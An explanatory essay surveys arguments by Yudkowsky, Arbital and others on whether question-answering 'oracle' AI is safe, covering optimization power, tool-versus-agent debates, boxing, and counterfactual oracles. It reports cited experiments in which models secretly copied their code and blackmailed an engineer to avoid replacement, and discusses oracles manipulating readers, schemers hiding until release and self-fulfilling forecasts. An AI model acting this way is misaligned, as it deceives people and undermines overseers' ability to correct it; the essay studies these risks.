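# Why Yudkowsky and Arbital argue that oracle AI remains dangerous

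## The oracle proposal and the texts that criticise it

An oracle AI is a proposed kind of superintelligence (an artificial mind far more capable than any human) that only answers questions. Engineers might ask it why a reactor design keeps failing, or doctors might ask which molecule would block a virus. It would reply in words, and people would decide what to do with each answer and could discard any that seemed suspicious. Nobody would give the machine robots, money or authority. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki page on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence.

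Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, known until 2013 as the Singularity Institute), has argued since 2008 that this restriction provides much less safety than it seems to. People had often suggested the idea to him by then, and in *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) gives their usual opening: "Why not just have the AI answer questions, instead of trying to do anything?" They commonly added that such a machine would need no goals, and so would not need to be "Friendly", Yudkowsky's early word for a powerful AI whose goals are good for humanity. Writing down good goals for a superintelligence looks extremely hard, and much of the proposal's appeal is that it seems to avoid this work by having the machine supply knowledge and leaving the values to humans.

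### Oracles, genies, sovereigns, tools and boxes

The debate uses several overlapping terms for kinds of AI. An oracle answers questions and leaves the person who asked to act on the answers. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* defines a genie as an AI that carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign pursues long-term goals in the world on its own, without asking for instructions along the way.

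Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used the term "tool AI" for software that works out and displays information or plans and leaves people to act on them. His example was Google Maps, which shows a route that the driver may take or ignore.

A boxed AI is one whose builders have tightly restricted its channels to the outside world. Boxing limits what a machine can reach, while the word "oracle" describes what its builders want it to do. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, notes that oracles are usually assumed to be boxed and that some people treat the study of one as the study of the other. The distinction matters because builders can add walls and filters without settling what the machine inside them is trying to achieve.

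Computer scientists already used the word "oracle" for an imaginary black box that instantly solves some fixed class of problems, including problems that no program can solve. A reader complained about the clash in a comment under the Arbital entry. Bostrom's oracle, by contrast, has to work out its answers, and Yudkowsky's critique begins from that fact.

### Why Arbital counts an oracle as a genie

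Arbital groups oracles under "Task AGI", its preferred name for what Bostrom calls a genie. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can handle the full range of problems that people can. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines the type as an AGI that follows a series of human orders, each limited enough in scope to be completed with bounded effort and resources. An order to answer a question fits this definition because the task ends once the answer is given. The entry lists oracles beside two other subtypes: AIs that modify themselves little or not at all, so that their programmers mostly know how they work, and "behaviorist genies", which understand matter very well but model human minds little or not at all.

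The same entry gives four reasons why a Task AGI might be easier to make safe than a sovereign, most of which are conditional.

- The AI can consult its user before and during a task. This helps only if the AI recognises that an instruction is ambiguous.
- It can do with less power. A sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could, whereas the builders of a Task AGI could in principle hold it at the level that its tasks require, if they can solve the safety problems of doing so.
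- Its tasks end. They take up a limited region of space and time. To get this benefit, the designers must make sure that the AI does not rate the outcome higher and higher as it puts in more effort.
- Its users have less to explain. Describing "cure cancer" so that the AI does not kill the patients is still difficult, but it may be simpler than giving a machine a complete account of what is good.

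By the entry's estimate, all this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The drawback is that a machine that obeys orders tempts the people who give them for as long as it runs, while a sovereign does so mainly during its development. An earlier wording, preserved in the entry's revision history on LessWrong, also raised the worry that the reduction in difficulty might be an illusion.

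Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another researcher on AI alignment, argued in the comments about how much is gained by building a genie instead of a sovereign. Christiano compared a genie with an AI that predicts what its users would order and acts on the prediction. He thought that waiting for real orders added little safety and was a severe handicap, since humans would have to take part in every medium-term or long-term decision. Yudkowsky thought it more than 50% likely that a sovereign is much harder to build than a cautious genie that describes its plans and lets people check them. But he also gave some probability to a sovereign being only 1% harder, because nearly all the difficulty lies in problems common to both, such as getting an AI to do anything one specifies. In that case, restricting an AI to answering questions would probably make the task only slightly easier too, because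 an oracle's builders must also get it to do what they specify.

Arbital also records advice from Yudkowsky that explains how he approaches criticising oracles. He wants people to think about sovereigns first, list everything that could go wrong, and only then ask which of those problems a more limited design makes easier. Most people who propose oracles begin with the limited design, and people who begin there tend to cross problems off too early.

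### Where the critique is written down

*Dreams of Friendliness*, a blog post from August 2008, continues an earlier post on proposals that describe an AI's behaviour in everyday words, for example that an AI rewarded by human smiles will make people happy. Yudkowsky treats the oracle as another such proposal. Much of the post is a conversation in which an imagined proposer retreats step by step, from an AI that just answers questions, to the same AI in a solid box, to an AI whose goal is to have no effect on the world except through its answers. The post contains no formal model or experiment, so its force depends on whether the reader finds each reply convincing.

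Four years later Karnofsky published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute, complaining that it had neglected the difference between tools and agents. Yudkowsky (2012) answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, with help from Luke Muehlhauser and Carl Shulman. He renamed Karnofsky's proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle", which brought tool AI within the scope of his older argument. The reply is partly a defence of the institute, and that part has little to do with whether oracles are safe. Yudkowsky reasonably points out, for instance, that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, I. J. Good and Isaac Asimov had not seen tool AI as the obvious answer to the dangers of AI, so his institute was hardly negligent in not discussing it. In the more relevant technical passages, he asks what an instruction like "show the user a plan" would become once somebody had to write it as mathematics.

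A few months earlier, Muehlhauser (2012) had published a related critique, *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs*, which sorted the proposals into AIs with goals about answering and systems with no goals. According to LessWrong's summary of the argument, an oracle with goals still affects the world through its answers, so it is safe only if those goals are fully compatible with human ones, and anyone who could guarantee that could build a Friendly AI instead.

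The remaining texts come from Arbital. Its founders wanted a successor to Wikipedia, with clear explanations of mathematics and a better way to hold debates online. According to the team's post *What's up with Arbital?*, both efforts failed, the first because too few people would spend the time to write good explanations. The project ended in 2017. According to the LessWrong team's February 2025 announcement, *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, Yudkowsky had by then written roughly a quarter of a million words for it, most of them about AI alignment. The team had moved Arbital's public pages to its own wiki with MIRI's help. The old site had become slow and often failed to load. GreaterWrong, an alternative front end to LessWrong, hosts a mirror that predates the move.

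The entries on oracles seem to date from 2015 and 2016. LessWrong's copy of *Oracle* was last edited on 16 December 2015. A companion entry, Yudkowsky's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, dates from March 2016 and was updated that April.

Arbital has no finished case against oracles. Its *Oracle* entry consists of two sentences, a definition and the remark about boxing, with no argument. The one-line description of the neighbouring entry on boxed AI is more openly sceptical: "That'll make it safe, right??" The longest treatment is Yudkowsky's unfinished *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, named after an imagined AI whose only output is whether a checker accepted its proof of a preset theorem. It opens with a polished dialogue between Alice, who likes oracles, and Bob, who doubts them. The dialogue breaks off at a note to "finish the conversation", followed by lower-case jottings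 under the words "Work in progress" and then a short list of morals.

So the critique must be pieced together from a blog post, a reply to a critic and an abandoned draft, written over some eight years for different purposes. The pieces fit together well enough but do not all deserve the same weight, since a line jotted down for Bob is weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's considered view than a paragraph he published under his own name. Summaries can also mislead. LessWrong's wiki follows its account of *Dreams of Friendliness* with the example of an oracle that kills everyone by turning all matter outside its box into computing hardware in order to answer more accurately. That example is not in the post, where the catastrophe Yudkowsky mentions is a universe filled with tiny users who ask tiny questions and get quick, easy answers.

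### The early defence, and what Yudkowsky does not claim

The main early defence of oracles is *Thinking Inside the Box*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom. It covers much of the same ground as the critics. According to the LessWrong wiki, *Thinking Inside the Box* reviews ways to measure an oracle's accuracy, methods of physical confinement, the difficulty of programming an AI to do nothing but answer questions, and the psychological weaknesses an oracle might exploit to manipulate its questioners. The wiki says the paper concludes that an oracle is "probably" safer than a free AI. The paper's own wording is more guarded, saying that an oracle might in general be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous. The paper concedes a great deal for a defence of oracles, including that even so narrow a design poses considerable challenges.

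A reader of *Dreams of Friendliness* asked whether making the first Friendly AI an oracle would be a worthwhile extra precaution, or would add only two "bits" of safety to the fifty that the theory already provided. Yudkowsky replied that because Bostrom thought the concept might be important, he reconsidered every year or so how much safety it would add. He said the proper name would be "Friendly Oracle AI", since the builders would not skip any of the theoretical work, the proofs, or the AI's understanding of the word "should". On this view, restricting an AI to answering questions may be a sensible addition if its goals are already right, but Yudkowsky rejects the hope that the restriction can replace the work on goals.

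Yudkowsky's claims are also narrower than their reputation in other ways. In the 2008 post, he wrote, "I'm not saying that you couldn't build an Oracle". But he called it a big and nontrivial problem to give the machine the goal of doing nothing to the outside world except answering the programmers' questions in the way the programmers meant. He said an oracle must be as hard to build as a Friendly AI if one could ask it, in plain English, for the code of an AI that always does the right thing. That argument would not apply to an oracle that could only handle questions about chess.

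The 2012 reply is just as qualified. In it, Yudkowsky allows that a planning oracle "might be the right suggestion". He thinks it unlikely but not impossible that people could build a smarter-than-human oracle that does not rewrite its own code, and he says that none of the failures he describes is certain to happen. He is therefore some way from thinking that oracles are hopeless, and closer to Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom than the labels "critic" and "defender" suggest. They still disagree about how much safety the restriction adds, and whether that safety is worth the lost usefulness.

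Yudkowsky makes three arguments against the oracle proposal. The first is that finding a good answer to a hard question among an immense number of bad ones takes a powerful search, which is dangerous when the AI's goals are even slightly wrong. The second is that answers are actions, because they change the world through the people who read them, so a goal about answers can go wrong as badly as any other goal. The third is that an oracle restricted enough to be safe could not be used to do anything decisive, so humanity would be as exposed as before to the next AI that somebody builds without the restrictions.

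## Why answering hard questions takes powerful optimization

Yudkowsky wrote in *Dreams of Friendliness* that "the AI needs goals in order to decide how to think", in reply to the common claim that an oracle would need no goals.

Suppose that doctors ask an oracle for a molecule that blocks a virus. Nearly all the strings of text it could print are gibberish, and most of the rest describe molecules that do nothing or harm the patient. To find one of the few that work, the machine must choose which data to look for, which patterns in them matter, which lines of thought deserve more computing time, and when to stop. Yudkowsky also assumed in 2008 that it would have to rewrite its own code to become clever enough. Most of the options at each point are unhelpful, so the machine needs a criterion for choosing among them, and a criterion that steers all these choices towards good answers functions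 as a goal. Yudkowsky accepted that people might dispute the word "goal", but he insisted that the pressure towards good answers must exist and must be very strong.

So far, the argument gives the oracle only the goal of answering well. The case for danger also depends on the claim that strong optimization for one thing tends to bring about other things. Yudkowsky's example is natural selection, which favoured our ancestors only for leaving copies of their genes but produced creatures with desires of their own, who have since altered much of the Earth's land. People who imagine an oracle picture only the intended effect, which is safe enough when boiling a kettle but not when optimization is strong.

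Yudkowsky also offered an explanation for why people overlook the need for goals. Someone who is asked the time and says "7:30" doesn't notice wanting anything. But the answer depended on a desire to reply, a brain shaped by evolution, a watch that somebody designed, and the ability to turn one's head, learned in infancy. People model a question-answering AI on their own minds, and they leave out the machinery because they have never noticed it in themselves.

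### Measuring the search in bits

Two months later Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, put a number on how narrow a target is. Rank all the possible outcomes by preference, then count those at least as good as the one achieved. If there are N outcomes in all, and G of them are at least that good, the optimization power is

log₂(N / G) bits.

Each extra bit of optimization halves the set of outcomes that are good enough. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later LessWrong post, gives the example that achieving the second best of eight outcomes takes log₂(8/2), or 2 bits. Suppose an oracle's question has 2^100 possible answers, about 2^10 of which work. Finding one that works then takes 90 bits, and a machine guessing at random a billion times a second would need almost forty billion years on average. Even 2^100 is a small space, since a hundred bits is only about a dozen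 characters of text.

The figure measures how small the target is, not the effort needed to hit it. A reader complained that it doesn't account for how many attempts a search needs, and Yudkowsky agreed that one kind of search may get stuck where another succeeds immediately. He also used the measure to explain the "7:30" illusion, in which people give little credit to a solution that comes to them easily, even when a chimpanzee could hardly find it.

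A large number of bits does not show that a mind with wants is involved. Yudkowsky mentions a coin that always lands heads, and remarks that nobody needs to say the coin "wants" to. If such a coin is tossed 90 times, the run of heads scores 90 bits compared with a fair coin. A printed table of logarithms also hits a very narrow target, because people did the calculations years before. So the measure supports the first half of the 2008 argument, that good answers to hard questions come from selection somewhere. It doesn't show where the selection happened, or what else might be done by whatever did the selecting.

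### Whether a searcher must have aims in the world

Skalse (2019), in *Two senses of "optimizer"*, argued that the word has two meanings. An optimizer can be a program that solves an optimization problem, as a linear program solver does when it finds the cheapest mix of ingredients that meets a list of requirements. It can also be a system that, like a person, takes actions that reliably push the world towards some state. A system can be one kind of optimizer without being the other. The solver only outputs its answer, while a simple learning agent that looks up each move in a table can steer its environment without any internal search. Skalse thought that parts of *Dreams of Friendliness* conflated the two meanings, and knew of no good argument that a solver would start steering the world just by becoming more powerful.

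One reader imagined a program that tries to speed up its search by choosing, from many candidate programs, the one that will finish soonest. A candidate that broke into a nearby wireless network, stole money and ordered extra hardware might finish soonest, and the program would then run it even though nobody had specified a goal about the outside world. The same reader proposed ranking candidates by a fixed formula that estimates their speed, so that stealing hardware would not improve a candidate's rank. The danger of a search therefore depends on what its criterion measures as well as on how hard it searches.

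The other suggestion was that training could turn a solver into a steerer, without the solver having to change itself. Engineers usually make neural networks by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, had examined the case in which the trained network itself runs an optimization process.

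*Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a set of working notes posted on LessWrong in April 2022, extends this argument. A consequentialist is a system that chooses its outputs by what they will bring about, without ignoring any route to its objective. The notes argue that training a predictor on a fixed body of past data, so that manipulating people never earns it anything, may not be enough to prevent this. Long before the predictor can do anything dangerous, it makes thousands of choices a second about which inputs to weigh and which computations to run, and training shapes those choices to serve accuracy. If it later becomes able to hack the computer it runs on, the natural extension is to use that ability for accuracy too. The notes hedge this claim heavily, calling it a default assumption and conceding that a general predictor does not logically have to behave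 this way.

A critic in the comments thought that gradient descent would work against a schemer, because a clumsy schemer must come before a perfect one. The clumsy one sometimes mistakes training for the real world and distorts a prediction to influence events. This makes the prediction less accurate, so training weakens whatever produced the distortion. The reply was that a clever enough schemer would behave perfectly until its release. The critic answered that the same reasoning would equally support a predictor that behaves perfectly in training and afterwards shows everybody a picture of a paperclip. The critic seems right. Good behaviour in training cannot rule out a hidden schemer, but showing that one is likely takes a further argument, beyond the point that a search needs some criterion to guide it.

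### Karnofsky's tool and the Rubik's Cube

Karnofsky had raised a similar doubt in 2012, starting from ordinary software. In the passage that LessWrong reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he quoted the 2008 argument, called it vague, and said it did not explain why powerful optimization could not run in "tool mode". As he described them, tools and agents both use a fixed set of data to calculate which action would score highest on some measure. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool displays it, along with its likely results and some alternatives. If programmers can separate calculating from acting, they can leave the acting out. He considered it a category error to describe such a program as "wanting" anything. He also answered the point about gathering knowledge by saying that a tool that needs more data can report what it needs and why, and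 people can decide whether to fetch it.

In a discussion with Jaan Tallinn, a donor to the Singularity Institute, Karnofsky wrote the idea out as pseudocode for a "Google Maps AGI". It amounts to four steps:

1. Turn the user's request into a utility function U, a rule that gives each outcome a number.
2. For every possible action, predict the outcome from the fixed data.
3. Score each outcome with U and keep the best action found so far.
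4. Report the winning action in a form that the user can explore.

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* calls four components "magical", meaning that nobody has explained how they work. They are a grasp of what the user wants, a world model that predicts outcomes, a planner that finds a good action without trying every one, and a function that explains the result. The last includes the unstated problem of choosing what to tell the user.

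The planner matters most here because step 2 cannot work as written. Even Google Maps does not check every route. A* search, a standard method, uses a rough estimate of the remaining distance to decide which roads to explore first. Faster versions return a route that scores within a known factor of the best. The answer therefore depends on how the program searches as well as how it scores routes.

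The Rubik's Cube is harder because, although anyone can check whether a list of moves solves it, there is no perfect way to measure how far one position is from another. By Yudkowsky's account, mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that solves any position in at most 20. Unaided human planning does not find such solutions, so people studied the puzzle's structure and wrote a program that searches in a way no brain can. Yudkowsky concluded that a planning oracle would have to do original computer science and write its own code to improve on their results.

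That is a good reply to anyone who hopes to copy a human "prediction algorithm" and run it faster, but a weaker objection to the distinction between tools and agents. The program that solves the cube is the kind of tool Karnofsky had in mind, since it searches hard, prints a list of moves and doesn't turn the cube itself. Only inventing the program took broad intelligence, which humans supplied. Yudkowsky expected that a machine able to invent such a program as well would look much the same inside whether its builders called it an oracle or an agent. Karnofsky expected the builders to be able to separate the steps, though he said he was not highly confident.

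### When the danger lies in the plan

Yudkowsky returned to the question in September 2021, in long written conversations with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. Ngo thought that an AI might understand the world much better than humans do yet be far less of an agent. Evolution shaped people to survive and to seek power over one another, whereas engineers who train an AI to answer questions give it little reason to develop long memory, persistence or an interest in its own situation.

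Yudkowsky answered that nobody can train a system to be excellent at driving red cars and expect it to be unable to drive blue ones, because the two skills have too much in common. He thought that solving hard scientific problems and gaining power over the world also had a lot in common, and that people underestimated how much because they did not know what either involved.

Ngo then asked about a planner that only writes its plans down for people to read. Yudkowsky did not see what would make this safe. If an AI designs a nanomachine, it makes no obvious difference whether the AI sends the DNA sequence straight to a laboratory or a person reads it and types it into an email. He asked Ngo to consider an imaginary time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to the most paperclips. It has no mind or desires, but if killing its builders leads to more paperclips, it will emit outputs that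 kill them. On this view, the danger comes from searching effectively for a way to reach a difficult outcome, regardless of what does the searching or who carries out the plan.

Ngo described a planner that works only on hypothetical situations, and Yudkowsky conceded that it might be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. He said that if someone gave it the actual world as its hypothetical, it would become the system everybody feared, without any internal change. Nate Soares, who was moderating, objected on behalf of sceptical readers that describing a plan is different from carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought one line of code would remove the difference.

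This argument is better than the one from 2008 because it no longer depends on the oracle having aims of its own, so Skalse's distinction does not refute it. It depends instead on the claim that few of the plans that would achieve something very hard are good for people. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Raemon reconstructs a conversation in which the researcher John Wentworth makes this claim explicitly. Wentworth imagines a list of every plan that would cure cancer, and argues that many of them are dangerous even before any agent chooses one. Most of the plans involve acquiring resources, because resources help with nearly everything. Most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan has to respect all of them.

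Ngo replied by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument keeps the same form each time, but it plainly fails for chess, and he guessed that it also failed for the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, so something other than its form must explain where the danger begins. One candidate is how much of the world a task requires reasoning about. A chess program deals only with the board, while a person can reason, in an example from Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, from a chess move to prize money to a rented car to a trip for milk. Ngo asked whether the first AI able to do some very useful task would need that kind of reasoning, and he did not think anyone had shown that it would. Success at mathematics does not settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky had also put theorem-proving among the safer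 hard tasks.

Wentworth's list has another weakness. A search that starts from methods people already use may find an acceptable plan before a terrible one, because it does not draw at random from all the plans that would work. Ngo hoped for something similar, an AI that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that an AI that designs nanomachines and spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal. But he agreed that a system that could drive only red cars was possible in principle. His prediction was about what machine learning would find first, so experience can test it.

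### What language models have shown

In 2021, Ngo saw some evidence against Yudkowsky in OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which could do many reasoning tasks without being much of an agent. Yudkowsky attributed this to an enormous number of shallow memorised patterns, and doubted that larger versions alone would lead to general intelligence. He also argued that GPT-3 supported his own view, because its breadth suggested that AI gains many abilities together, whereas the economist Robin Hanson had expected it to need separate training for each field.

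Companies train these models in two stages, which makes them a fair test. In the first stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a fixed collection. Its guesses cannot change the text, so training never rewards it for steering anything. In the second stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This rewards steering directly, at least within those tasks.

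West (2023) asked who had been right in 2012 in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* One respondent called it roughly a draw, because AI had become more general than the tool camp expected but remained surprisingly passive. Another thought developers would build agents anyway unless somebody coordinated to stop them. That forecast has held up better, since companies now use language models as agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Gwern had given an economic reason to expect this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues that pure tools would be less capable and less valuable than systems that can act.

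Some of these agents have also pursued goals that nobody gave them. Bengio's *Introducing LawZero* cites an experiment in which a model learned that its developers were about to replace it and secretly copied its code to where the new version would run. In another test, Anthropic's Claude 4 chose to blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement. These results support Yudkowsky's warning that optimization produces more than its designers ask for. They are weaker evidence that answering questions caused the behavior, because the models had learned from text by people who want to survive and had then been trained to succeed at tasks.

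The evidence favours Karnofsky and Ngo on the narrower question of whether answering a broad range of questions well requires a committed agent, since models first gained that breadth from training on prediction. It does not show that prediction alone can reach the hardest answers, because the strongest models of 2026 have all been trained with reinforcement learning as well.

### Predictors designed to have no aims

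If the problem is what the search rewards, designers might keep a powerful search and remove the reward for influencing the world. One proposal on LessWrong is an oracle that searches its model of the world for a fixed number of steps and gives its best guess, without modelling what that guess will cause. Deceiving people requires predicting how they will react, so such an oracle could not set out to deceive anyone. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* develops this idea, arguing that a computer that found the simplest model predicting everything on the internet would have no reason to include in it the fact that a computer, itself, was doing the predicting. It would be awkward to question, because it would have no concept of receiving a question. One reader objected that nobody knows how to guarantee such ignorance, and a comment on Skalse's post suggests that a strong enough learner could work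 out from its data what it is, and then how its operations might affect the data it receives.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has the most developed plan. He and his colleagues proposed a non-agentic "Scientist AI" in 2025, and his nonprofit, LawZero, is working on it. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", roughly a system's means of acting. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two, but Yudkowsky doubts that they can be separated this way.

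The core of the design is a Predictor that estimates how probable statements are. To keep it from absorbing the motives of the people whose writing it learns from, the designers relabel the training text. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* says they label measurements, the outputs of computer code and proven theorems as facts, and everything else as a record of who said what. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that declares its product safe. The Predictor learns that the company said so, and has to judge the product's safety from all the evidence.

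*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team led by Bengio, also requires "consequence-invariant" training, in which each run uses a fixed set of data and nothing the Predictor's answers bring about feeds back into the run. However hard training then optimizes for accuracy, it never favours a Predictor for its effects on the world. The team shows that a perfectly honest Predictor meets this requirement, and that using it is safe if the guardrails around it are adequate. But real training stops short of perfection, so the team also has to ask whether it could pass through dangerous, less accurate Predictors on the way.

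In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that an agentic predictor is unlikely to arise by accident, because such predictors make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors. But by Yudkowsky's measure, good answers are exponentially rare too, and a search finds them because it selects for them. The rarity of agentic predictors is reassuring only if selecting for accuracy does not also favour them, and the 2022 notes argue that it would on hard enough problems.

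LawZero intends the Predictor to do more than answer questions. It could also check the plans of other AIs, for instance by forecasting what would happen if an agent installed a proposed software patch. Bengio has told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that the same mathematics can turn the Predictor into an agent that keeps its guarantees. If he is right, this would answer what Wiblin, the podcast's host, calls the biggest practical objection until recently, which is that the world wants agents. Critics still doubt that the method will be as sound in practice as in theory, or that it will arrive in time to matter. Even a predictor with no aims can change the world. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that once somebody acts on a forecast, the forecast becomes one of the causes of what it describes.

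## How answers act on the world and how goals about answers fail

Any answer can affect the world, as forecasts do, because people act on what they read. Viliam_Bur, a LessWrong user, argued in the 2012 thread *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* that planning and acting are not always separate, because speaking to someone is already an act. Defenders of oracles accept this. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out the Scientist AI proposal, grants that a question-answering oracle can be viewed as an agent that affects its environment indirectly, and that this would be worrying if the oracle had goals about the real world.

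Any human adviser changes the world in this way too. The danger Yudkowsky has in mind arises only if the machine can also predict how its readers would respond to each possible answer, and if its criterion for a good answer depends on what happens afterwards. The search then selects answers partly for the effect that readers' reactions would have on the score.

Arbital's *User maximization* gives a way to spot the problem in a design. Suppose an AI picks the policy most likely to result in it carrying out its user's instructions. If the instructions are fixed before the AI starts choosing, it can raise that probability only by doing the job better. But if the AI can influence the instructions, the same formula also rewards getting the user to ask for something easier, even if nobody programmed the AI to manipulate the user.

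### Goals that sound harmless

The crudest goal for an oracle is to answer as many questions as possible, no matter who asks them. Humans ask slowly, and many of their questions are hard. *Dreams of Friendliness* mentions a world full of tiny users with tiny questions, where a sufficiently powerful AI would answer more.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi and Johannes, describes a less fanciful version. An oracle that maximises its total accuracy across all its predictions does best when people ask it many easy questions in quick succession, while one that minimises its total error does best if people stop asking. Either might give a worse answer today to influence what people ask tomorrow. The usual remedy is "myopia", meaning that the oracle considers each answer on its own. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) bases its case for using predictive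 models safely on the assumption that the model never sacrifices an early prediction to make later ones easier. Myopia addresses the problem of the tiny users, but a myopic oracle may still choose a self-fulfilling answer.

Karnofsky's planner, the "Google Maps AGI", was supposed to show people a plan and its consequences. *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* translates this into a goal of increasing the match between the user's beliefs and reality. But a machine can improve the match by changing reality as well as beliefs. In Viliam_Bur's example, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle replies that there is no way and that the patient is certain to die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the forecast of death proves accurate and the disease is gone at no cost.

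One participant in the thread objected that the answer fails by its own standard, because it says the disease will not go away. Another replied that builders might well define success as an easy answer that is technically correct. A better objection was that a tool would find the answer first and decide separately how to present it, so it would not choose an answer because presenting it would make it true. On this view, the tool would behave in the deadly way only if builders programmed it to. Someone responded that a general-purpose predictor has a lot of data about itself and might take its own output into account like any other fact. The patient's case therefore counts against a particular goal, and a design that actually kept the two steps separate would avoid the problem.

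Judging answers by how good the outcome is creates the opposite problem. Accuracy stops mattering, and the AI may say something false because believing it will lead people to bring about the outcome the AI rates highest. That might be tolerable if the AI rated outcomes correctly, but then its builders would already have done the work on values that the oracle was meant to avoid. Rewarding the AI for the user's happiness is worse, since it gives the AI a reason to persuade the user to take drugs.

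Users might instead insist on plans they can understand, since an oracle might report that some DNA sequence produces a protein that cures cancer when nobody can check even that the protein folds as described. Builders would then have to include "understandable" in the criterion. If the score depends on whether users feel that they understand, the most persuasive explanation scores highest. If it depends on whether their beliefs turn out true, the problem in the patient's case returns. Arbital lists "Explaining things to programmers without putting the programmers inside an argmax" as an open problem. An argmax is the option with the highest score, and the score here is how well the AI is "explaining". The same list includes finding a utility function under which an oracle would not wish to optimize its programmers, so the entry does not rule out that somebody could find one.

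The imagined proposer of 2008 had a more drastic idea, which was to forbid all effects except those of talking to the programmers and to give any violation infinite negative utility. Yudkowsky replied that a computer cannot think without moving electrons, and perhaps spinning a hard drive. The drive's gravity shifts objects in the next room by the width of a neutron or so, and chaotic physics can amplify such a shift into a difference in the weather. Every option, including silence, therefore has some probability p above zero of a forbidden effect. If u is the utility of everything else, the expected utility of each option is

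p × (−∞) + (1 − p) × u = −∞.

All the options tie, so the goal gives no basis for choosing between them. Yudkowsky admitted that this version was silly, though he had heard people propose it. A large finite penalty for effects above some threshold would avoid the infinity, but somebody would have to define which effects count. In the comments on Arbital, he warned that an AI given a naive instruction to minimise impact could rearrange the whole universe to do so. Even a perfect definition would not solve the main problem, because the rule exempts any effects of somebody reading an answer.

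### A forecast that causes a bank run

Aiming for accuracy can go wrong even when the oracle answers only one question, cares about nothing afterward and never says anything false. Suppose an invented bank's depositors stay calm if the oracle's published forecast puts the chance of failure below 0.5, and the bank then fails with probability 0.10. If the forecast is 0.5 or higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.98.

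Suppose the oracle's builders score it by squared error, a standard measure for forecasts. When the forecast is q and the true chance is p, the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The term (p − q)² is the penalty for misstating the chance. The term p(1 − p) remains even for a perfect forecaster, because the event is uncertain. Normally a forecaster cannot change p and does best by reporting it, but here the forecast determines p. Announcing 0.10 gives an expected loss of 0.09, while announcing 0.98 gives 0.0196. An oracle that minimizes expected loss would therefore announce a 0.98 chance of failure and so cause the run, and its forecasting record would look excellent.

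*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) distinguishes two properties of forecasts. A forecast is self-fulfilling, or a "fixed point", if it equals what the forecaster believes once it is published. It is "performatively optimal" if it earns the best expected score. Both 0.10 and 0.98 are fixed points for the bank, but only 0.98 is performatively optimal.

Optimal forecasts are often dishonest. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that they are typically unstable on reflection, meaning that the forecaster would no longer believe them after making them. To see why from the formula, suppose the depositors reacted gradually, with each small rise in the forecast frightening a few more of them. An oracle whose honest answer was somewhat below 1 could then overstate the danger slightly. The misstatement would add almost nothing to its expected penalty, because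 the square of a tiny number is even smaller, while the extra panic would make failure more certain and reduce p(1 − p) by more.

### Scoring the oracle only when nobody reads it

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, removed this incentive by changing when the oracle earns its reward. Their counterfactual oracle answers as if it expected nobody to read the answer. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone, and an automated system waits to see what happens and scores the hidden answer against it. The rest of the time, the oracle gets nothing and shuts down before people see what it wrote. They write the reward as

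R = I × S(F, o),

where F is the quantity in question, o is the answer, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. The oracle therefore does best by reporting the expected value of F given that nobody reads the report. In the only cases that earn anything, o has no readers through whom it could affect F.

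For the bank, suppose the chance of failure after an erasure is 0.10. Writing 0.10 still has an expected loss of 0.09, but writing 0.98 now has an expected loss of 0.8644, so the oracle does better by writing 0.10. Usually there is no erasure, so the public reads 0.10 and the depositors leave their money in the bank. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same result with a causal diagram of the design, in which no arrow runs from the actual state of the world to the oracle's reward.

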